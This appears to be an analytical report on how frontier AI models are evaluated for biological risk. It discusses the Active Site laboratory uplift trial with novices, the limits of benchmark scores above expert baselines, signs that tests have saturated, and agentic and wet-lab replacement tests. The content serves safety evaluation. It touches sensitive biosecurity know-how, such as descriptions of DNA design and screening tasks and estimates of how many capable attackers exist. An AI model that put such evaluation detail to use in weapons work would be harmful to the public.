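The researchers expected AI to help most with cloning, where much of the work is planning, and least with cell culture, where much of the skill is manual and visual. They found the reverse. If tacit knowledge were the main barrier, AI should have helped least with cell culture.

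The bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found better explains the cloning result, because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for that task. CloningScenarios, one of the benchmarks used to pick the models, tests this kind of planning. The models led that benchmark, yet their users did no better at cloning than the internet group. The interval for cloning includes a gain of almost 70%, so the result doesn't prove that the benchmark has no predictive value. It does show that a model that leads a benchmark on a skill won't necessarily give usable advice on a task that needs that skill.

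The distinction affects forecasts of uplift. If the main barrier was a lack of tacit knowledge, improvements in written answers would help only a little, and uplift might stay low while scores rose. If bad advice was a large part of the barrier, uplift should rise as models make fewer mistakes, as the 2026 models already do.

### Expert questions and inexperienced users

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that experts write the benchmark questions. The benchmark results support this, since novices gained a lot from AI when they were given an expert's question and much less when they had to find the question themselves.

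If expertise makes AI more useful, participants with more biology experience should have benefited more. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, they appeared to benefit less, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody with more than two weeks of relevant practice could enrol, so all the participants were near-beginners, and the result is only weak evidence about how much a trained biologist would gain.

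The other explanation is that participants did not use the models well. People often get worse answers from a model than it can give. The average person in the AI group wrote 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). According to the researchers, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could not count images uploaded to Claude.

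People who used AI more did not do significantly better in cell culture. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but the data are compatible with heavier use more than doubling the odds of success. Heavy use can also be a sign of trouble, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help. The AI group's opinion of the models became less favourable between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them. The AI group's disappointment suggests that the quality of the advice was at least part of the problem.

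It is also unclear whether more features would have helped. In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers found a version of ChatGPT with voice and video distracting, and some of its instructions were to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The Active Site participants' short course was general and included no examples from the study's tasks. A trial could measure the effect of user skill directly by adding a third group with several days of training in using AI for laboratory problems.

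### What the trial can exclude

The trial gives good evidence against a very large average effect of mid-2025 models on novices. The pooled estimate gives about a 2.5% probability that AI multiplied success on a typical task by more than 2.62. The trial also rules out the higher forecasts for this group. If the true completion rate with AI had been 27%, as the median forecaster expected, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been less than 1 in 200.

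The trial does not rule out that AI access doubled the completion rate or modestly reduced it. The few participants who finished the core tasks tended to succeed at everything. If success in cloning had been independent of success in virus production, only about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed both, but 5.2% and 6.6% completed all the core tasks. The averages therefore depend on which group happened to receive a few able people. The trial also cannot show how AI affects exceptional people, who may matter most to a safety evaluator. A group of 77 has only about an even chance of including anyone of a kind that makes up 1% of the population.

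The conditions of the trial also limit what can be concluded from it. The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and treated the tasks as separate exercises, so a participant who succeeded at all of them had still not completed a real project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only 156 hours and could not ask anyone for help or study at home. Righetti, in his METR post, adds that other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial with the plain model may understate what people will eventually do with it. He still thinks the result should lower estimates of current risk compared with what most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

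### The time between passing experts and helping novices

A model had outscored the median virologist on SecureBio's virology test by February 2024. The last session of the Active Site trial took place 18 months later, with considerably stronger models, and the researchers still found no significant gain in completion.

The estimate that benchmarks run at least 18 months ahead of laboratory uplift depends on the threshold used. Counted from April 2025, when o3 outperformed 94% of virologists, the interval is only four months. It has no end date yet, because no published trial has found significant uplift in completing this kind of work. However, the trial had low statistical power, so AI might have been nearly doubling completion rates for some time without the researchers being able to detect it. In that case, the true delay for a modest effect could be short or zero.

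It is safer to conclude that models outscoring the median expert was a poor indicator of when uplift would become visible in a laboratory. It was an early signal, which is what a company needs when deciding whether to start work on safeguards. But a company that took it as proof in early 2024 that models gave novices dangerous help would have overestimated the effect, judging by the trial.

The trial and the computer studies suggest an order of events. Models first passed experts on benchmark questions. By mid-2025 they were helping novices answer such questions and speeding up some laboratory tasks, but they were not clearly increasing the number of people who finished the whole sequence. If this order holds, time to success and progress through steps should change before completion does, so a repeat of the trial should treat these two measures as more than secondary results.

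### Why one trial gives no conversion from score to uplift

The Active Site trial cannot provide a rule for converting benchmark scores into uplift, partly because its result reflects a mixture of models. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. Splitting the results by model would not help much, because people who preferred one model may differ from those who preferred another.

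Suppose the mixture was equivalent to a model scoring 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Suppose also that a model scoring zero gives no uplift (a risk ratio of 1) and that uplift rises linearly with the score. The pooled estimate of 1.42 at 40% then predicts a risk ratio of about 1.55 for GPT-5.5, which scored 52%. Extending the interval in the same way gives a range from 0.66 to 3.1, which covers anything from a drop of about a third in novices' success rate to a tripling.

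Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes a straight line. Uplift might stay near zero until models stop making a particular kind of mistake and then rise quickly, and a single trial fits that pattern equally well. Uplift might also depend on a skill that the virology test does not measure. Two trials with different models would show a direction, but distinguishing a straight line from a curve takes at least three, and more if each result is as uncertain as this one.

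Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing AI, so there is a practical reason to build such a series. Each trial would have to keep the same tasks, pass marks and recruitment rules, and give every AI group one fixed model with a known score on the same version of the same benchmarks. After Active Site's sessions ended, but before anyone knew which participants were in which group, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original level because they had supplied too little material to reach it. This was reasonable within one trial, but a change like this between two trials would look like a change in uplift.

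A series of trials as large as Active Site's could detect large changes in success on tasks that many people complete. If a newer model raised success in cell culture from 69% to 85%, a trial with about 80 people per group would have a good chance of showing that it was better than the older one. Detecting a rise to 75% would take almost 700 people per group. Results on the steps within each task should be more informative than final completion, because more people reach the steps than the end.

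The series could also show which benchmark's scores most closely follow gains in the laboratory, and evaluators could then give that benchmark more weight. Righetti points out that scores on many biology benchmarks are highly correlated, so it may take several trials to tell them apart. Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose using trials to build a benchmark. They would run one or more large trials, identify where AI helps or misleads people, and turn those points into a benchmark that evaluators can run on every later model. Such a benchmark would at least start from problems that novices had.

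Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the study, and would treat the 2025 result as the baseline.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some biosecurity researchers argue that trials with novices test the wrong people for uplift. Trained biologists know what to ask, notice poor answers and can already do the physical work, so they should benefit from a better model sooner. If so, a company that waited for significant uplift among novices would respond only after people with partial training had already gained a lot. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

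The main reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would cause mass harm if able to. The United States would have about 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. If AI gave the ability to half of the people with PhDs, it would add 0.1 capable attackers on average. Raising the success rate of the 300 others by about 0.03 percentage points would add the same number, and no trial could detect so small a change.

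This arithmetic assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to become attackers and that they act alone. It also assumes that novices gain something, but the gain might be zero for a project much harder than the trial's tasks. The argument therefore depends on whether a given year's models give novices a small chance of success or none, and the Active Site trial cannot distinguish the two. Both sides have a point, so it makes sense to test both novices and experts. The lack of expert trials is the bigger gap in the evidence.

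Such trials would also be a fairer test of the benchmarks. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are the kind a working virologist would ask a colleague, so a rising score should predict how much a model helps virologists better than how much it helps beginners. The weak link between scores and results in 2025 might partly reflect the choice of participants. Evidence from computer-based trials is mixed. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, though neither gain was statistically significant. Later trials with PhD-level biologists found clear gains in written work but did not test whether they could do more in the laboratory.

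Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift among trained biologists. Righetti explains why these trials are harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight because it is more likely to produce something hazardous. He argues that researchers should start piloting designs now. Active Site mentions PhD students as one group it could extend its method to.

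Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, so randomly dividing a small number of them could easily leave one group much stronger. For example, one group might have more professors with twenty years of practice, and the other more postdoctoral researchers with three. A crossover trial is one way around this. Each expert does one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it, and half of them start with AI, so each person's results are compared with their own. The design needs pilot work to show that the two tasks are equally hard, but it could produce a usable result with far fewer than 153 people.

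## Recognising when scores stop carrying information

Between trials, evaluators use benchmark scores to rule out danger in weak models and to see how much better each new model is than the last. Scores can no longer rule out danger once models pass the expert baseline, but they still show improvement until they saturate, which can be years later. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a model first beat the median virologist in February 2024, and scores were still rising in September 2026.

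People often confuse models outscoring experts with scores reaching their maximum. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic's model card for the Claude 4 models had called the virology test saturated because its model had outscored the experts. The best score on the test at the time was o3's 43.8%. If that were the practical maximum, more than half of the questions would have to be unanswerable or have wrong answer keys, which Ho and Berg consider implausible for a test that experts had reviewed so thoroughly. In SecureBio's own runs, the best score has since risen by 14 points. Righetti, writing for METR, makes the same confusion when he says that many benchmarks saturated in 2025 and could no longer give a clear "no" on risk. They stopped being able to give a clear "no" when models outscored the experts, whether or not scores had stopped rising.

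### The logic of rule-out and rule-in

A low score was good evidence of safety because a model needs the knowledge these tests measure before it can help much with the work. A model that cannot answer a specialist's questions about failed experiments probably cannot guide a novice through them. A high score does not show that a model can guide a novice, because the novice may be unable to use what the model knows.

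A benchmark score below the experts' can change an evaluator's estimate of risk much more than a score above it. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices serious help. Suppose also that 95% of models that give serious help beat the experts on the benchmark, as do 60% of models that give little help. If the new model scores below the experts, the chance that it gives serious help falls from 20% to about 3%. If it scores above them, the chance rises only to about 28%.

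The 60% chance that an unhelpful model would still beat the experts rises as models improve. It might have been 10% when hardly any model could beat them, and a high score would then have raised the evaluator's estimate to about 70%. As the chance approaches 100%, a high score stops changing the estimate. The Active Site trial suggests that the chance was already high in 2025, because its models had outscored experts and still produced no significant gain in completion.

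A rule-out was never certain, because the model may have refused the questions or the evaluator may have elicited its abilities badly. It also assumes that help below expert level does not matter much. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the virology test and experts scored 22.1%. A model scoring 15% would have been well below the experts but would have answered about three times as many questions correctly as the novices. The 2024 planning trials found no significant gains from models of that period, which gives the assumption some support, but they were too small to settle it.

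Ruling in a risk requires a result that would be unlikely if the model were harmless, such as a large and significant gain in a laboratory trial. Benchmark scores above the expert baseline do not meet that standard. Ho and Berg call them "highly ambiguous", although they give the virology test more weight than the others because it is difficult and targets tacit knowledge.

Companies have mostly responded to high scores with precautions, without claiming that the scores confirm the risk. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It called the step precautionary and provisional, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that models enabled amateurs to make such weapons.

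OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows similar reasoning. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI treats it as High but notes that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has read high scores in both directions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names biology as the area of highest concern because the model's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the virologists' average, and concludes that the model offers limited practical uplift to someone who already has training. xAI bases this on the safety thresholds in its own framework. A rule-out at three times the expert average cannot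 rest on a comparison with experts, so xAI needs some other reason to believe that danger starts at a higher score.

### Epoch AI's review of June 2025

Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI covered eight companies. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological risk results. Among the others, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, so losing a benchmark mattered more to some companies than to others.

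Ho and Berg judged that, of the three benchmarks companies used most, WMDP and the relevant parts of LAB-Bench had largely saturated, but the Virology Capabilities Test had not. They also thought the virology test was by far the most informative about real risk. WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz, and ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, tests for errors that a real user could avoid by looking up the published procedure.

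The review's closing discussion describes the public benchmarks as "essentially entirely saturated", although the body makes an exception for the virology test. The exception is right, since the test's scores kept rising for more than a year after the review. In December 2025, Cai said that many of the tests SecureBio tracks were "pretty much saturated", but did not name them. Evaluators need to know which tests have saturated because they can still use the others to follow the trend.

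What a test has already established still holds after its scores saturate. Ho and Berg argue that anyone who regards tacit knowledge as a major barrier should become somewhat more worried once models do very well on tests of it. But evaluators can no longer use a saturated test to tell the next model from the current one.

### Signs of saturation

One sign is that successive models score within sampling error of each other. On SecureBio's pathogen test, three OpenAI models scored within two points of each other over five months. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% in June, and OpenAI then reported 65.9% for Astra. However, two models need to differ by about 14 points on this test before the difference is clear, so steady but modest improvement could look much the same. Scores that stay flat over several releases from several companies would be stronger evidence.

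Another sign is that scores level off below 100%. Some questions have a wrong answer in the key, and others are ambiguous enough that a well-informed person could reasonably answer differently. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. On a 322-question test, each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so a rise from 93% to 94%, or about three more correct answers, could be chance. Even a perfect model would score only two points above the 93% model, so the test could not clearly show any improvement over it.

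A test stops showing the trend once scores are closer to the practical maximum than the smallest clear difference between two models. If the maximum is 95%, this happens at about 91% on a test of 322 questions, 87% on a test of 100, and 84% on a test of 60. Smaller tests therefore saturate earlier, even if their questions are just as hard. Comparing two models question by question makes smaller differences clear, which keeps a test useful for a little longer.

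Errors in the answer key lower scores more under SecureBio's all-or-nothing scoring, because one wrongly keyed statement makes the key wrong for the whole question. If the key is wrong on 1% of statements and each question has seven statements, about 7% of questions have a wrong key. At 3%, the share is 19%, and a perfect model would score about 81%. An evaluator who expects scores to reach 95% before levelling off might then mistake a saturated test for a slowdown in the models' progress.

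Evaluators can look for wrong keys by checking whether models from different companies choose the same "wrong" answer. A question that asks which of seven statements are correct has 127 possible wrong answers, so unrelated models would rarely pick the same one by chance. But they might share a misconception from similar training text, so specialists should then answer the question without seeing the key. An unusually high score can also be a warning. If specialists confirm that 5% of the keys are wrong and a model scores 98%, it has reproduced some of the wrong answers, most likely because the key was in its training data.

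The most useful sign is a gain that appears only on a harder test. If a new model is flat on every test, it may simply be no better than the last one. If it is flat on the easy tests and higher on the difficult ones, the easy tests have probably saturated. xAI reports results for two successive models that fit this pattern fairly well:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench, multiple choice (computational biology) | 93.8% | 93.8% |
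| WMDP (biology part) | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| LAB-Bench practical questions, multiple choice | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| xAI's internal biosecurity version of the virology test | 44.1% | 47.8% |

Scores did not change on the two tests where they were already 90% or more, and they rose on the three where they were lower. This pattern is only suggestive, because only the LAB-Bench gain is large and the gain on the virology test is well within sampling error. Ho and Berg's verdict on LAB-Bench may also have been premature. xAI's model still gained almost ten points on it, so at least the parts that xAI uses have not saturated for that company.

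An index that combines many tests through a logistic model offers a similar check. If SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index keeps rising while one of its tests stays flat, that test has probably saturated. SecureBio lists detecting saturation as one purpose of its dashboard.

Refusals can make a test look more or less saturated than it is, depending on how they are scored. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% with them counted as correct, so it refused 16 questions. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit on ability. That is reasonable for a safety decision but misleading for judging saturation, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it did not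 refuse, or 86%, which is the better figure for judging the test.

### Where each benchmark stands

The table gives the best published scores from OpenAI's and xAI's model cards and from SecureBio's tests of OpenAI models. Google's or Anthropic's models may have scored higher in some rows. For SecureBio's tests, the table leaves out models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Astra's scores on OpenAI's own tests are the share of answered questions it got right, calculated from the two scores that OpenAI publishes.

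| Benchmark | Expert baseline | Best score | Model and date | State of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench, multiple choice | None in xAI's card | 93.8% | Grok 4.5 and 4.6, August 2026 | Probably saturated |
| WMDP (biology part) | None in xAI's card | 90.9% | Grok 4.5, reported August 2026 | Saturated |
| OpenAI's tacit knowledge test | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 86% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably saturated |
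| LAB-Bench practical questions | None in xAI's card | 80.7% | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Still rising |
| World Class Bio | No single figure | 67.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Experts passed, no rise since June |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% (median) | 66.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Experts passed, flat since April |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% (median) | About 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Experts passed, still rising in June |
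| Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's run | 22.1% (average) | 57.8% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Experts passed, still rising |
| Virology Capabilities Test, xAI's run | 22.1% (average) | 67.4% | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Experts passed, small rise |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 57% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Experts passed, saturation disputed |
| ProtocolQA, short answer, OpenAI's run | 54% (80th percentile) | 44.4% | GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | Experts still ahead |
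| ProtocolQA, short answer, xAI's run | None in xAI's card | 87.0% | Grok 4.5, reported August 2026 | Not comparable with OpenAI's run |

### Scores that depend on who ran the test

The two virology rows differ by almost ten points, and the cause could be the models or the testing. OpenAI reports that 57.8% was the highest score SecureBio had seen, so SecureBio had either not tested the Grok models by then or found lower scores for them than xAI did. xAI reports only an "accuracy", without giving the answer format. The format matters because, as Ho and Berg point out, ordinary multiple choice and open-ended answers are easier for models than marking every correct statement, which SecureBio's experts had to do.

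OpenAI's run of the virology test gives an idea of how much two careful testers can disagree. Its Astra score works out at about 60% of the questions the model answered, compared with SecureBio's 57.8% for a pre-release version, which is an unremarkable difference. The gap between xAI's and SecureBio's figures is four times as large, so an evaluator should not put those figures on one trend line until someone has run both models the same way.

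Reported scores on ProtocolQA differ much more. xAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6 on the short-answer version, while no GPT-6 model scores above 46% in OpenAI's run, even if refusals count as correct. The two companies probably used the same questions, since OpenAI's version has 108 and xAI's percentages match 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108.

The more likely causes are the instructions, the grading and the tools. xAI asks the model to identify the single most important mistake in a procedure, while OpenAI describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. A lenient grader would also raise the score, and so would web access, because the original procedures are public. The drop of more than seven points between the two Grok models is within the sampling error of a 108-question test, so it isn't good evidence that Grok 4.6 is worse.

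For the same reason, xAI's scores do not show that its models have beaten the experts. OpenAI's 54% expert baseline comes from 19 scientists with PhDs, whose answers OpenAI graded by its own method. If xAI grades more generously, the scientists would also have scored higher under its method. Running their original answers through xAI's grader would settle part of the question with little extra work.

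OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, although Astra was right on only 57% of the questions it answered. On a test of 156 questions, that score would leave too little room to detect further improvement only if the practical maximum were below about 68%. That would mean even an excellent model could not match the answers to roughly a third of the questions.

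The test's highest achievable score may be low, because the questions come from individual scientists' experience and a failed experiment often has several reasonable explanations. The low expert threshold of 36.4% also suggests that specialists often disagree with the answer key. But experts could equally score low because the questions are hard and the key is right, in which case models still have plenty of room to improve. OpenAI gives no evidence for a low maximum in the card. Before it drops the series, it should have specialists check the questions that every model gets wrong, because this is one of the few tests that uses unpublished procedures and short answers, and it would be hard to replace.

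### Where models still fall short

ProtocolQA, in OpenAI's version, is the only test in the table on which experts are still ahead, but this gives little reassurance. The 54% baseline is the 80th percentile of 19 people's scores, roughly the fourth or fifth best, so Astra may already be close to the typical scientist or ahead of them. A rule-out also requires that the model need the missing skill in order to help. A model that misses errors in an altered procedure may still be a useful assistant if a novice can look up the correct published version.

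Low scores can still be informative about a higher level of danger. OpenAI's "Critical" level in biology covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction for this level, based mainly on unpublished laboratory data, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. The thresholds are judgements about where concern should start, not scores that experts reached. OpenAI based them on internal discussion and outside expert advice, including a survey of 14 specialists for three of the tests.

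One of the four shows how saturation could mislead in the opposite direction. The model uses measurements of some variants of a protein to rank the others by how well they should work. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and OpenAI's threshold is 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, Astra 0.528 and GPT-6 Sol 0.534.

These results are flat enough that the test may have a practical maximum near 0.53. Laboratory measurements contain random error that no model can predict, so the best achievable ranking score is always below 1. If the maximum on this test is below the 0.600 threshold, no model can cross it, and every future model will pass as safe. The three models may instead be equally good at this task, since a simple protein model scored 0.288 and there is no sign yet of where the limit lies. OpenAI or its partner could estimate the limit by repeating some of the measurements,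 because the agreement between the two sets would show roughly how well any model could do.

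## Replacing saturated benchmarks without losing the trend

When a test saturates, evaluators have to move to a harder one, which breaks the trend line. If a model scores 88% on the old test and 45% on the new one, a chart joining the two scores would show a sharp drop even though the model hasn't become worse. The new test needs room for scores to rise, and evaluators need a way to place its scores on the old scale. Test makers have tried harder questions, agentic tasks, and tests that use laboratory experiments to check whether the model was right.

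### Harder questions

The simplest replacement is a harder version of the same test. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1,912-task successor to LAB-Bench. Most of the new tasks require a written answer instead of a choice from a list. LAB-Bench also gave the model the figure it was asked about, but in some of the new tasks the model must find the figure in a full paper, or find the paper first. On matching parts of the two tests, the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2.

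Less of the test bears on biological risk than the number of tasks suggests. About 72% of the tasks test whether a model can find and read information in papers, patents, clinical trial records and databases. The total also counts each figure and table question three times because each is presented in three ways. Only 125 tasks ask the model to find an error in a laboratory procedure, and 14 ask it to plan a complete experiment. Those two groups matter most for uplift, but a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the error-finding tasks and 26 on the planning tasks. The tasks are also public, so they can leak into training data.

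OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) covers more kinds of research work, with 750 tasks written by 173 scientists. Each task has a scoring guide of about 25 criteria, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, did best, earning 57.6% of the points on average and passing 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. Every model failed the same 171 tasks.

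LifeSciBench's size is an advantage for tracking, because with 750 tasks a gap of just over four percentage points between models is larger than sampling error. GPT-5.5's pass rate was five points higher than GPT-5.4's, a gap that would be within sampling error on the 322-question virology test. Models also have the most room to improve on LifeSciBench tasks that require files, and novices in a laboratory would often need help with a photograph or a set of measurements. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those that came with data, images or links.

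The content is less relevant to measuring uplift. The tasks were written by PhDs with at least two years' experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies, and they include drug development and explaining findings to colleagues. A model could improve at these without becoming more useful to a beginner. Liu and colleagues also caution that scores measure ability on separate tasks and do not directly estimate the effect on research. Neither test comes with a score for human specialists, so an evaluator can follow the trend but cannot tell when models surpass them.

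### Agentic tasks

Agentic tests check whether a model can finish a piece of work, which is closer to what a user wants from it. SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* is the best-documented biosecurity example. AI companies were already using its tasks in 2025, and the full paper came out in June 2026.

The model receives an assignment, a programming environment and specialist software, and submits a file that a program checks against fixed criteria. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. One task is to design pieces of DNA that will join into a given longer sequence. Another is to write code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure. The third concerns the security checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It has no published method, so the model has to work out its own approach.

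The researchers ran eight models ten times on each task. They also paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of programming in Python to do the same work. The table gives average scores, leaving out refused attempts:

| | DNA design | Robot programming | Task without a published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
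| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 | Refused over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 | Refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 | Refused all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 | Refused all |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Experts | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.22 (13 people) |

\* The model refused at least half of its attempts.

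The paper reports that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. On the task without a published method, this result covers only the four models that answered often enough to be scored. Gemini beat all 13 experts there, but Claude Sonnet 4 beat only 54% of them. Three of the four had their lowest scores on this task, and Qwen3.5 did equally badly on the robot task. The researchers conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at working out something new.

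The expert baseline is probably too low. The experts had to write code for work that many of them would normally do by hand or with a ready-made design tool, and some lost points to programming errors. They also got no feedback between tasks, and such feedback might have led them to spend more of their five hours checking their answers. SecureBio says in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that models most consistently outpaced the experts at coding, and suggests that the task without a published method may be the more relevant measure for biosecurity.

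*ABC-Bench* was already becoming less useful as an early signal by the time the paper appeared. On both the DNA design and robot tasks, half of the models scored 0.90 or more. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older models, did better at DNA design than GPT-5.4, so scores on that task no longer track release date. Scores on the remaining task could still rise, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table refused it completely, so an evaluator can continue that series only with versions of the models that have no safety training.

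ABLE has the same problem. Its nine tasks follow a protein design project from planning, through finding data and choosing software, to judging the results. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, reports that three of six models refused every task and that the others were inconsistent. In June 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, but refused the high-level planning. Only three of the nine tasks have expert baselines.

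SecureBio also runs ReproBAIT, in which a model rebuilds a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions reached 82% of the original tools' performance on average. The score does not depend on an expert's answer key, and a model could in principle outperform the original tool.

BixBench, released in March 2025, shows how quickly an agentic test can saturate. It asks agents to analyse biological data by writing and running code. According to *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, a preprint from April 2026, leading agents at first answered only about 17% to 21% of its open-answer questions correctly. Other researchers then removed or rewrote ambiguous questions to make a 50-question version, on which scores were much higher. In *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, Mirror Physics claims that its own agent answered 46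 of those 50 questions correctly (92%). Liu and colleagues call the original mostly saturated as well. Better models explain part of the rise, but some of the apparent difficulty came from faulty questions. Evaluators who see low scores on a new test should check for faulty questions before assuming the test will remain useful for years.

### Tests that end in a laboratory

A laboratory result can show whether a model's answer works even if no one knows the answer in advance. *ABC-Bench* includes a small test of this kind, which SecureBio ran in June 2025 with OpenAI's o4-mini. A person gave the model a commercial kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs of a laboratory robot. The model wrote the robot's code, and the person ran it unchanged and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the right DNA.

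The model did better here than in simulation. The researchers think this is because it did not always check its own code in simulation, while in the laboratory a person kept returning errors until the code ran. The result therefore applies to a model with human help. Three successes also leave a lot of uncertainty, because a model that succeeds only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three attempts about one time in 20.

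OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a larger project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine technique for joining and copying DNA, and scientists tested them and reported the results back to it without giving advice. GPT-5 suggested 44 versions of one step over five rounds and 13 versions of another step in a single round. The best combination gave 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure, and three repeat experiments confirmed the gain.

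That figure doesn't measure uplift, because OpenAI compared GPT-5's procedure with the standard one, not with what the scientists could have achieved in the same number of rounds without AI. Most of the gain also came from the single round, which improved its step 36-fold, while the five rounds of learning from results improved theirs 2.6-fold. The early measurements were also too high, and many of the best proposals did less well when the scientists retested them. Choosing the best of many single measurements tends to pick results that are high by chance. If none of the 44 versions had helped and the measurements had a standard deviation of 30%, the best would still have looked about 66% better than the baseline on average.

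Tests like this can give an early signal, more slowly than a benchmark but faster than a trial. Each round took one or two days, so five rounds might just fit into the time a company has before a release. A robot could save some of the labour. In OpenAI's project, a robot found nearly the same relative improvement for one of GPT-5's procedures as people did, though it produced about a tenth as many copies. Each test needs a new problem, because OpenAI has published the solution to this one and a later model could look it up. Since trained scientists did the work, the results are better evidence of what a model offers specialists than of uplift for novices.

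### Joining the old series to the new one

An evaluator can connect two tests by running the same models on both, a technique that exam boards use to compare exams from different years. Plain percentages do not work for this. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 88% on the old test and 12%, 25% and 45% on the new one. The old scores are 47 points higher on average, but adding 47 points to a new model's 65% on the new test would give it an impossible 112% on the old one.

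Converting scores to log-odds avoids the problem. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of its odds, so 75%, which has odds of 3 to 1, becomes 1.10. Under the logistic model that SecureBio and Epoch AI use for their indexes, an AI model's log-odds on a test depend on its ability minus the test's difficulty. If the two tests have the same slope, the gap between their log-odds is the same for every AI model.

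| | Old test | New test | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 12% | 0.41 | −1.99 | 2.40 |
| Model B | 75% | 25% | 1.10 | −1.10 | 2.20 |
| Model C | 88% | 45% | 1.99 | −0.20 | 2.19 |

The average shift is 2.26. A new model that scores 65% on the new test has log-odds of 0.62, and adding 2.26 gives 2.88, or about 95% on the old test. If faults in the old test's answer key keep real scores below 95%, the converted figure shows what the model would score on a version without those faults.

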